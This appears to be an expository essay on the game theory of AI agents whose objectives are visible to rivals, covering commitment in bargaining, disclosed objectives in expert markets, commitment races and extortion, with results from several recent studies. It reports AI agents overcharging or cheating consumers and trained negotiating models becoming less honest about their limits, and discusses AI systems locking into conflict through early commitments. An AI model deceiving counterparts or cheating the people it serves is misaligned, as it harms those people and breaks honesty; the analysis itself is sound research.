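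In the quantity game, A earns 16 − *s*²/4 if B cannot see a bonus of *s*, and 16 + 4*s*/3 − 2*s*²/9 if B can. With a bonus of 0.3, A loses about 0.02 if the bonus is hidden and gains about 0.38 if it is visible. The loss is tiny because A's output was already the best reply to B's, and a small step away from the best choice loses almost nothing. A visible bonus also changes B's output, which B did not choose to maximize A's profit, so even a small change in it matters to A. A small bonus therefore needs little visibility. A bonus of 0.3 raises A's expected profit if B has more than about a 6% chance of seeing it, compared with 53% for a bonus of 3.

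The argument fails when players choose from a short list of actions, because a small distortion may not change anyone's choice. In the entry game, for example, a penalty of 1 would not have changed what anyone did. Heifetz and colleagues also leave out infinitely repeated games, which usually have so many equilibria that nobody can say which one a small distortion would lead to.

The theorem is of limited use to an owner because it guarantees a gain in only one direction, and the owner has to know which. The gain may also be very small. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example of two people fishing in the same lake, where each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. If both care only about their own results, each makes an effort of 4 and earns 16. If one of them also counts half of the other's gain as a loss, and the other knows it, the spiteful one's effort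 rises to about 4.52 and the other's falls to about 3.87. The spiteful one then earns about 16.02, a gain of 0.02, while the other earns about 14.98, a loss of 1.02.

Alger also says that a degree of spite helps a player when more effort by one side makes effort less worthwhile for the other, and that a degree of altruism helps when it makes effort more worthwhile. The quantity game fits the first case, and the price game fits the second because a higher price at one firm makes raising prices more worthwhile for the other.

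### What survives when successful objectives spread

Heifetz and colleagues dispute an old argument in economics that competition drives out any firm that does not maximise profit. Suppose that firms copy the objectives of the highest earners. In a population of profit-maximisers, each earning 16 in the quantity game, a newcomer with a visible bonus of 3 earns 18, so others copy it. The process settles at a bonus of 2.4, where each firm earns 11.52, less than when all of them maximised profit.

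A version of this game covers the case where objectives are only partly visible. If firms see each other's objectives in half of their encounters, the bonus settles at about 1.26 instead of 2.4. The bonus vanishes only if firms never see each other's objectives. Some distortion also survives when firms observe objectives with limited noise, or when a firm can fake its objective at a cost, in which case firms end up looking more biased than they are.

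In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. This differs from the conclusion of Heifetz and colleagues, who had studied one family of distortions at a time. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed every possible preference, in games with a limited number of actions.

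The reasoning is easiest to see in the quantity game, although it has more actions than the theorem allows. Suppose every firm has the 2.4 bonus and produces 4.8. Some newcomers then arrive that can recognise one another. They produce 4.8 against the existing firms and earn the same 11.52, but produce only 3 against each other and earn 18. They do at least as well as everyone else in every encounter, so they spread. Theorists call this recognition a "secret handshake". The result is efficient for the firms but not for their customers, who pay more.

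Dekel and colleagues found that when players cannot see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, which in the quantity game means 4 units each. They also found that every strict equilibrium, in which any player who switched alone would do worse, is stable. For outcomes without deliberate randomness, these conclusions largely hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. However, a strict equilibrium that is bad for everyone may stop being stable if there is any chance of seeing preferences.

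All of the gains from distortion therefore depend on rivals being able to see the firm's objective. Most of these models assume that they can, without explaining how. Announcing an objective is not enough, because rivals have as much reason to doubt the announcement as they had to doubt an unverified penalty in the entry game.

Defenders of the assumption reply that players can learn what others want by dealing with them repeatedly. In the quantity game, B's agent could start at 4 and then respond to A's last output. A would produce 5.5, B would cut to 3.25, A would go up to about 5.9, and within a few more rounds they would be very close to 6 and 3. B never needs to see A's bonus. But this doesn't show that A needs the bonus, since a patient profit-maximiser could produce 6 every time and get the same response. B learns how A behaves, which several different objectives could explain.

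### Rivals that ignore the objective

A firm gains nothing from a visible objective if its rival does not respond to it. When A adopted the bonus, B's profit fell from 16 to 9 because B's agent adjusted to A. If B had instead visibly bound its agent to produce 4 units no matter what, a bonus of 3 would have earned A only 13.75. A's owner would have done better without the bonus, and both firms would have earned 16.

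DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton develop a theory of this in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. They observe that earlier models consider only agents that choose the best response to the other side's preferences, and that a rival can exploit such agents by adopting a visible objective of its own. The quantity game is an example of the game they study. If A's agent counts a third of B's profit as a loss, A earns 17.28 against a profit-maximiser, and B's profit falls from 16 to 12.96.

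They therefore add agents that always take the same action, and let each side see what kind of agent the other is. Altruistic and spiteful objectives then lose their special status. A population with such objectives can persist, but so can one in which everyone plays the ordinary equilibrium action, and neither can reliably drive out small groups of newcomers that do equally well.

Next they suppose that the effort of thinking reduces an agent's payoff. An agent with a utility function has to work out its best response to each opponent, which an agent with a fixed action doesn't need to do. In a single game, any such reduction, however small, makes the fixed equilibrium action the only stable strategy. The secret handshake fails for a similar reason, because recognising one's own kind and treating them differently takes more thought than always doing the same thing.

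The result can reverse when agents play many different games. An agent with fixed actions needs a separate action for each game, and learning and storing each one takes resources, while an agent with a utility function can use the same function in every game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two games with different stakes, over 30 rounds of evolution. If the penalty for storing each extra number was high enough, the population settled on a single utility function, usually with some altruism or spite in it. If the two games were nearly the same, agents that used one fixed action in both won.

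This result shows that utility functions can win, but it is weak evidence that they usually do. The researchers raised the storage cost until the population almost always settled on a utility function, which required making it 100 to 200 times the cost of working out best responses. They concede that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to reason only once and must store a separate rule for every new situation.

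A business that sends one AI agent into thousands of markets could give it a fixed rule for each market. These rules would protect the agent from rivals that exploit its flexibility, but somebody would have to write and update them all. A single objective takes much less work, so the business may accept some exploitation.

### An experiment with disclosed objectives

In these models, an objective is valuable because it changes how a rival behaves. It can also attract customers. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this in a market for expert services such as repairs or medical treatment, where customers cannot tell which service they need, so an expert can easily cheat them.

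Each market had four experts and four consumers, who met only once. A consumer had a big problem or a small one with equal probability, but only the expert could tell which. Solving it was worth 10 to the consumer. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Every expert posted a price for each treatment. Consumers then picked an expert or took a sure 1.6 and left. Those who picked an expert had to accept whatever treatment they got and pay whatever the expert charged for it.

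Without rules, a selfish expert does best to give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, which leaves half of the consumers with their problem unsolved. In theory, competition pushes the price of the expensive treatment down to 3, and the market produces a total income of 12. If consumers could see that an expert wanted to maximise the combined income of both sides, they would know that it would always solve the problem. They could then pay up to 8.4 for the expensive treatment and still do better than by leaving. In theory, total income would double to 24.

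Erlei let human experts hand over their pricing and treatment decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind current ones. The planned sample was 300 experts, and a large majority delegated. In one condition, the agent had a fixed objective of maximising the expert's income. In the other, experts chose one of four instructions. The most popular were to maximise the expert's income and to maximise total income. About 20% of those who delegated told the agent to care only about fairness between the two sides.

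The consumers were 610 people in the United States, about 150 in each of four conditions. All of them saw the prices and knew which experts had delegated, and some also saw the agents' objectives. Each consumer made a choice with no rules in place, under a rule that experts could charge only for the treatment they gave, and under a rule that made experts liable for solving the problem.

The results without rules are below. Efficiency is the market's total income as a share of the maximum possible.

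| Agent's objective | Efficiency | Average income per consumer | Average income per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, disclosed | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fixed on self-interest, disclosed | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Fixed on self-interest, hidden | 0.51 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Efficiency rose only when experts chose their agents' objectives and those objectives were disclosed, because consumers could then tell the agents apart and moved to the better ones. Where experts chose the objective, disclosure cut the share of consumers who picked a self-interested agent from 53% to 11%, and raised the share who picked an agent that maximised total income from 20% to 58%.

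The self-interested agents had done well when objectives were hidden because their prices were lower. They asked 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, while the agents that maximised total income asked 4 and 8. But a self-interested agent always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5 for it, the price of the expensive one, so its customers would earn nothing on average. An agent that solved every problem would have left them with 2 on average even if it had always charged 8. When all the agents had the same selfish objective, disclosure instead led people to avoid them. The share who chose a human expert rose from 20% to 53%, and more consumers left the market.

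The results were similar when experts could charge only for the treatment they gave. Liability, an enforceable duty to solve the problem, made disclosure much less important, and efficiency did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Erlei puts the gain from disclosing chosen objectives at about 20 percentage points and the gain from liability at about 35, so liability was still the stronger remedy.

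These gains depended on the experimenter showing consumers the agent's real instruction, so experts couldn't lie about it. Real markets lack that guarantee. Experts earned the most, 1.9 on average, when their agents were selfish and consumers couldn't see this. In an ordinary market, a selfish expert would therefore have good reason to claim that its agent maximised total income, and Erlei expects consumers to treat such claims as cheap talk unless regulation backs them. The experts also didn't know that consumers might see the objective. If they had known, more would probably have chosen one that appealed to consumers.

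A disclosed objective also protects consumers only from the conduct it rules out. In separate simulations with Claude on both sides of the market, expert agents told to maximise total income overcharged 92% of the time when they were liable for solving the problem. Overcharging moves money from the consumer to the expert without changing the total, so their objective did not discourage it. Without liability, no consumer agent in these simulations hired an expert. Some experts would have treated them honestly, but the consumer agents could not see that.

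Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role. They ran 50 markets per combination of rules and objectives when the agents met once, and 15 per combination when the agents met for 16 rounds. Consumer agents saw prices but not objectives.

When the agents met once and experts were not liable, only the experts that maximised total income consistently attracted customers, by setting ruinously low prices. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers entered the market, but experts not instructed to consider the consumer kept cheating. Letting consumers recognise experts from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty. The consumer agents focused mainly on low prices and largely ignored which treatment would earn the expert more.

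Experts with considerate objectives rarely cheated in these markets, and total income rose, but most of the gain went to consumers. In Erlei's experiment without rules, experts who could choose their agent's objective earned about the same when consumers saw it (1.5) as when they didn't (1.4). An owner who gives an agent a considerate objective may therefore help customers a great deal but gain little, unless disclosure brings in enough extra business to cover the cost.

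## Bargaining when the other side knows what the agent wants

Two sides negotiating a single deal get nothing unless they agree, whereas competing firms can each earn something without an agreement. Each side in a negotiation therefore has good reason to find out the least the other will accept. An agent can win most of the gains if it visibly refuses to take less than a large share, but it can lose nearly all of them if the other side can see the least it would truly accept.

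### Demanding 80 out of 100

Two AI agents, A and B, can divide 100 between their principals if they agree on a split. Otherwise both principals get nothing, so either would be better off with any positive share. A's principal gives A a fixed objective that ranks every share below 80 as worse than no deal, and lets B see it. If B pursues its own principal's interests, it accepts 20. Two agents without such an objective might have settled on 50 each, in which case the objective gained A's principal 30 at the expense of B's.

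B's principal can do the same. Suppose both principals choose at the same time between an agent that demands 80 and a flexible one.

| | B demands 80 | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 80 | Neither gains | A gains 80, B gains 20 |
| A is flexible | A gains 20, B gains 80 | Each gains 50 |

A principal who expects a flexible opponent should demand 80, and one who expects a demand for 80 should be flexible. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side gets 80 and the other 20, but the principals have no basis for deciding which of them should give way. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each chooses at random. If the other side demands 80 with probability *p*, demanding 80 yields 80(1 − *p*) on average and being flexible yields 20*p* + 50(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. In 36% of cases, both sides then demand 80 and the talks fail. Each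 principal gets 32 on average, compared with 50 if neither could commit.

Larger demands do more damage. The next table gives the same equilibrium for games in which the only alternative to flexibility is a demand for 60, 80 or 90.

| Demand | Chance that each side makes it | Chance that talks fail | Average gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

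### Why both sides make incompatible demands

Commitments always hold in these games, but real ones sometimes fail, which can make clashes more likely. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes Crawford's influential 1982 model, in which backing down from a demand carries a penalty and each side knows only its own. An agent that would incur a penalty of 25 for accepting 20 would end up with −5, so it prefers no deal. Crawford showed that when high penalties are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance that the talks fail.

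The split of 100 shows how this can happen. Suppose each attempt to commit to 80 succeeds with probability *q*, and an agent whose attempt fails becomes flexible. Against an opponent who tries to commit, an agent that also tries earns 50(1 − *q*²) on average, and one that stays flexible earns 50 − 30*q*. Trying is better whenever *q* is below 0.6, and it is always better against a flexible opponent. If *q* is 0.5, both sides try because the other's commitment may well fail, so the talks fail a quarter of the time and each side expects 37.5.

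*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a stronger result, which Ellingsen and Miettinen reached in 2008. They found that if both sides can commit only before the talks, and attempts to commit may fail, both may be unable to avoid aggressive, incompatible attempts. The problem is worst when each side can demand all 100. A flexible agent then gets nothing from an opponent whose commitment holds, so it has nothing to lose by trying to commit too. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, both sides try, the talks fail 81% of the time, and each side expects 9.5. Staying flexible would earn only 5. If attempts never failed but slightly reduced the payoff of the side making them, an agent that expected its opponent to commit would stay flexible, and the opponent could take all 100.

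Very weak commitments do little harm. Tatur proves in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, outcomes approach the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, weighted by their bargaining power. In the example where each side demands 100, attempts to commit that succeed 10% of the time leave each side with 49.5 on average.

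Talks can also drag on instead of failing at once. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that some bargainers never change their demands. An ordinary bargainer can imitate them and wait for the other side to give in. Once both sides have chosen their demands, the outcome does not depend on the detailed rules of the talks, as long as both can make offers frequently.

Suppose A and B both demand 80, and a deal loses 3% of its value with each day of delay. In equilibrium, each gives in with a probability of about 1% a day. At that rate, the chance of getting 80 instead of 20 just offsets the loss from waiting. An ordinary bargainer therefore expects no more than the 20 it would get by giving in immediately, and most of the rest is lost to delay.

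An agent can earn more by demanding less. Suppose A demands 60 while B still demands 80, and each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is obstinate. B could get 40 by giving in, so it will wait only if A seems fairly likely to give in soon. When A doesn't, B quickly becomes convinced that A is obstinate. A could get only 20 by giving in, so it will wait even if B is less likely to give in, and it therefore takes longer to become convinced that B is obstinate. Foreseeing this, B gives in immediately about 90% of the time in equilibrium. A expects to get 56, compared with 20 if it demanded 80.

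In *Bargaining and reputation*, delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become very rare. If there are also many kinds of obstinate bargainer to imitate, the shares depend on patience. Two equally patient sides get half each, and a side twice as impatient as the other gets a third.

The outcome also depends on how well the bargainers know each other and on the voting rule. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, even though conceding carries a penalty. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies larger groups whose members can declare a minimum share in advance. If everyone must agree, at least one equilibrium always wastes some of the gains, but under majority rule none does, probably because the others can leave out a member who demands too much.

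### A true minimum and an inflated one

A's minimum of 80 was artificial, since its principal would have gained from any share. If the other side can see an agent's true minimum, the effect is the opposite.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and makes one final offer to a seller whose reservation value is 20. If the buyer knows the seller's reservation value, it offers 20, or a cent more to make sure of the sale. The buyer gains about 80 and the seller gains little or nothing.

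Now suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An offer of *x* has an *x*% chance of being accepted, and the buyer gains 100 − *x* if it is. The buyer's average gain, *x*(100 − *x*)/100, is highest at an offer of 50. The seller with a reservation value of 20 accepts and gains 30. A seller with a reservation value of 70 refuses, although any price between 70 and 100 would have benefited both sides.

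Secrecy therefore helps some sellers but prevents some deals. When the buyer can see every seller's reservation value, all sellers trade, and the buyer gains 50 on average while the sellers gain nothing. Hiding the values lowers the buyer's average gain to 25 and raises the sellers' to 12.5, so a quarter of the possible gains are lost.

If sellers can prove their reservation values, they can avoid this waste without giving up their advantage. A seller whose value is above 50 loses nothing by proving it, because it would otherwise make no sale. The buyer then knows that silent sellers have values below 50, but its best offer to them is still 50. A seller with a low reservation value can therefore safely stay silent, unlike the agent in the castle example, whose silence gave it away.

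The next table shows what happens to a seller whose true reservation value is 20 when its principal gives it a minimum of 60 instead. The buyer still values the good at 100 and makes the only offer.

| Seller's minimum | What the buyer knows | Buyer's offer | Seller's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the true value | The minimum | 20 | 0 |
| 20, the true value | Only the range from 0 to 100 | 50 | 30 |
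| 60, set by the principal | The minimum | 60 | 40 |
| 60, set by the principal | Only the range from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0, no sale |

A buyer who can make a final offer will pay only the minimum price it sees the seller will accept. The seller gains the difference between that minimum and its true reservation value, or nothing if the two are equal. Setting a minimum above its reservation value helps the seller only if the buyer can see that minimum, just as the penalty in the entry game helped only if the rival could see it.

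The seller can also set its minimum too high. Suppose the good is worth 20 to the seller, which knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best visible minimum is 60. The seller then sells 40% of the time and gains 40 on each sale, or 16 on average. With a minimum of 95, it would gain 75 on each sale but sell only 5% of the time, for an average of 3.75. Even the best minimum prevents half of the sales that would have benefited both sides.

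### Racing to commit first

In the split of 100, an agent that commits to demanding 80 while its opponent is still flexible gets 80. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gives AI agents a reason to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected results and disregard how a situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the other side to give in, and will usually give in to a believable threat itself. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit first.

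Coming first in a race to commit depends on what each agent knows as well as on timing. An agent that has learned of its opponent's commitment has to adapt to it, so learning about the opponent can be a disadvantage. An agent may therefore do better to commit while it still knows very little, but it may then make a commitment that it would have rejected after more thought.

Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each decide to resist and severely punish bullying. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, because one defines a fair split by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

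These standards can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and A could use all of it but B could use only 50 hours. With equal weights, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, no split satisfies both, although each has a respectable definition of fairness.

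Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents that foresee this may not choose better commitments. They would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing sooner. Costly fights are fairly rare among people but may be more common among programs, which can bind themselves more firmly by changing their own code. A program may also be harder to retaliate against and less deterred by damage to its reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome.

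An agent can sometimes protect itself by refusing to look at what the other side has committed to. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, but this influences the other driver only if they see it. If the other driver wears a blindfold and the first driver knows it, the first driver has no reason to throw the wheel away. But if neither side in the split of 100 can see the other's choice, they are back in the game where talks fail 36% of the time.

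### Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that agents do not have to give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly under 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. Committing to the $6 demand earlier does not change this. The table applies the same rule to larger demands, leaving out the slight reduction in probability.

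| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The proposer can know both the responder's objective and its rule and still gain nothing by asking for more, because the rule makes every unfair demand unprofitable on average. This holds even though the proposer cannot tell whether the responder will accept on a particular occasion. The responder must be able to keep to the rule, however, because once the proposer has demanded $6, the responder would earn more by accepting the remaining $4 every time.

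Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a related rule in the post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under this rule, an agent can accept a deal it thinks unfair only if the other agent gets less than it would from the fair deal. Suppose two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, earning 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do, and the second agent considers 12 each fair. If the first agent offers a deal that gives it 14 and the second agent 9, the second should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise anyone who could predict its choices would offer it only that deal. But it can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the first agent 11. The first agent then gets less than 12, so nobody gains by pretending to have a different idea of fairness.

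These rules can waste a lot when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer and the responder each believe they deserve $6 of the $10. The responder has to hold the proposer to an average of $4, so it accepts a demand for $6 only two thirds of the time. One deal in three fails, although neither side is trying to exploit the other. Real negotiations often cover many issues with no obvious even split, so the waste could be larger.

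In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called Stuart suggested giving each agent the share that the other thinks it deserves. Suppose the first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. The first then gets 11 and the second gets 12, which wastes less than the deal that gave them 10 and 11. But an agent's claims don't affect its own share, so it loses nothing by claiming that the other deserves very little. Another commenter therefore preferred to keep at least a small penalty for unfairness.

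Defining "equal" for two utility functions is also hard. Doubling every number in one agent's function changes none of its choices, but turns a split of 12 each into 24 and 12. Yudkowsky's post takes a standard of fairness as given. *Cooperative Oracles*, which develops the idea formally, lets each player have its own set of outcomes it considers fair.

Probabilistic refusal deters only proposers who take it into account. A proposer may have committed to demanding $8 before it knew anything about the responder, because it expected most opponents to give in. Refusing some of the time can't change that demand, and it leaves the responder with an average of $1.25 instead of the $2 it would get by always accepting. The proposer could also use the same method to punish responders whose idea of fairness differs from its own.

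Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to adopt policies that give nobody a reason to be stubborn. Critics answer that this is itself a standard of fairness, which AI systems with different origins may not share. Kokotajlo thinks that truly rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but is less confident about the AI systems people actually build. The $10 example shows that an agent can have a visible objective without rewarding unfair demands. But nobody has yet shown how to extend the method to every kind of negotiation without unacceptable drawbacks, and extortion raises further problems.

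### What language models do with a partner's preferences

Unlike the buyer who offers exactly 20, language models often don't know how to use what they have learned about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty, and each agent had a private utility function that gave every term a random weight. In some conditions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's top priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

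The table gives the results for Qwen3. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. There is no sign that it helped the seller, whose own results fell by an amount small enough to be chance. The agents understood the information. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning with more than 70% accuracy. But the agents did not use this knowledge to trade something they cared little about for something they wanted. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in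 return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, for example, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way.

The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues also had the agents state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals significantly more efficient. The ranked lists did not include the other side's reservation value, so an informed agent still didn't know exactly how much the other side would concede.

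The grocery experiment of Miceli-Barone and colleagues did reveal reservation values, and there too the informed side did worse. But the researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it according to its share of the gains. When a trained buyer that knew the seller's limit faced an untrained seller, the price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the gap between the two limits. Trained sellers moved the price in their own favour by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training method. With the stronger method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

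The trained agents also became less honest about their own limits, although nobody had rewarded them for lying. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available. Untrained models' failure to exploit a known limit is therefore weak evidence of what models could achieve with modest training.

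### Working out a hidden limit from an agent's offers

An opponent may be able to infer an agent's limit from its offers. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If each later increase were also 40% of the one before, the offers would level off at about $3,017, very close to Alice's budget.

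Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which each agent had a limit between $2,000 and $8,000 and raised its offers by a formula. Prediction programs that saw the offers estimated the limit to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer, with more noise early in the talks, but never lets an offer exceed the limit. This cut the programs' accuracy to between 33% and 40%. Adapting a program to the noise raised its accuracy only slightly, from 32.5% to 34.1%. The defence also reduced the share of successful negotiations from 97% to 90.4% and made the talks about 1.4 times as long.

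These results probably overstate how easily an opponent could infer a language model's limit. The simulated agents weren't language models, and they followed a formula that led them to their limits by the final round. On the other hand, the programs only watched, whereas a real opponent could make offers designed to test the limit or collect evidence over many encounters with the same agent.

The effect of the noise on prices is also unclear. Rani reports that agents kept at least as much of their gains as before, but measures this by dividing the final price by the limit. That ratio rose from 0.890 to 0.908, which for a buyer like Alice would mean spending slightly more of her budget and so gaining less.

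### Patience, capability and instructions

An opponent can also take advantage of an agent's impatience. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and a deal loses value with each round of delay. If a deal keeps 90% of its value per round for both sides, the side that makes the first offer gets about 53%. If that side instead treats a deal as keeping 95% of its value per round, and the other side knows this, it gets about 69%. A principal may therefore gain by making its agent more patient than itself. The two sides agree immediately in either case, so the principal loses nothing to delay.

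In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over how much to supply and for what total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The instructions told both agents how quickly each side's gains would shrink with delay. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. The best setting depended on the model and its role, so more patience was not always better.

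The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. This delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on the size of the penalty for delay. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An automatic check that rejects any contract below the principal's reservation value would protect users of the weaker models from most of these losses.

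Models from different companies divided the gains very differently, even though they had the same payoffs and instructions. When a model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. More capable models did not always get a larger share. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result among the top models. Knowing which company made the seller's agent may therefore help a buyer predict how it will bargain, even if the buyer doesn't know its objective.

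Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared models of different strength from the same company, using goods that people wanted to sell. Alongside the market that produced the 186 deals, the company ran three more with the same 69 employees and the same belongings. It revealed only at the end which market was real and how the four differed. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best.

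On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Instructions about bargaining style made little difference. Employees who had told their agents to bargain hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but almost all of this difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices they had chosen. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. This is evidence that skill mattered more than tone, but it doesn't test fixed objectives, because "negotiate hard" barely changes how an agent ranks outcomes, and the other side couldn't see the instruction. A visible minimum of 80 changes what the agent will accept, and it works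 because the other side knows about it.

The employees did not notice when they had the weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. People who cannot tell that they got a bad deal are unlikely to complain or switch to a better agent. These employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, so agents facing professional sellers may do worse.

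### How large the exploitation risk is now

A visible objective seems to pose only a modest immediate risk to someone using a strong model in an ordinary marketplace. Untrained opponents have mostly failed to profit from knowing an agent's priorities or its limit, and the difference between a strong and a weak agent may matter more. But this protection depends on opponents being unskilled, so it may not last. The models in these experiments are already behind the best current ones, and a small model needed only a little training on profit to take advantage of an unprepared partner.

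Even a simple program given the camera shopper's limit could demand $999 and never lower its price. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the only offer took almost all of the gains. The risk is therefore greatest when the opponent can make a final offer, or is a company that negotiates often enough to make training an agent worthwhile.

Keeping its true reservation value secret does an agent little harm in most purchases. Secrecy can prevent some good deals, as it did for the sellers with reservation values above 50, but an agent can still disclose its limit when the talks are about to fail and it has little left to lose. Publishing an inflated minimum is riskier. It can win the agent a larger share from a flexible opponent, but the agent must prove that the minimum is binding, and there will be no deal if the other side has done the same.

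## Threats aimed at what the agent values

Extortion means threatening to cause harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause, and demanding something in return for not causing it. An extortionist can leave the agent worse off than it started, whereas a failed negotiation leaves each side where it was.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a competitor who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against a business unless it leaves the local market. Suppose that an AI agent decides for the business, the competitor demands $100 in cash instead, and the advertisements would cost the business $300 and gain the competitor nothing.

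### How a threatener uses a known objective

A threatener has to choose what to endanger, how much harm to threaten and how much to demand. If the competitor can see that the agent cares about sales and not about the founder's reputation, it will threaten the sales. If the competitor could spend $100 on either advertisements that would cost the business $300 or a telephone campaign that would cost the business $120, the competitor will threaten to advertise.

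The agent pays if the payment is smaller than the expected harm it avoids. Suppose it thinks the competitor would advertise with probability *p* if it refused and with probability *r* even if it paid. It will then pay up to 300(*p* − *r*). If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, the limit is $120, so a demand for $100 succeeds and a demand for $150 fails. To get $150, the competitor would have to threaten more than $375 of harm or make itself more believable, both about advertising if the agent refuses and about holding back if it pays.

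Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, the competitor may need to build a visible penalty for backing down into its own agent's objective, like the monopolist in the entry game. A visible objective then helps the threatener at its target's expense.

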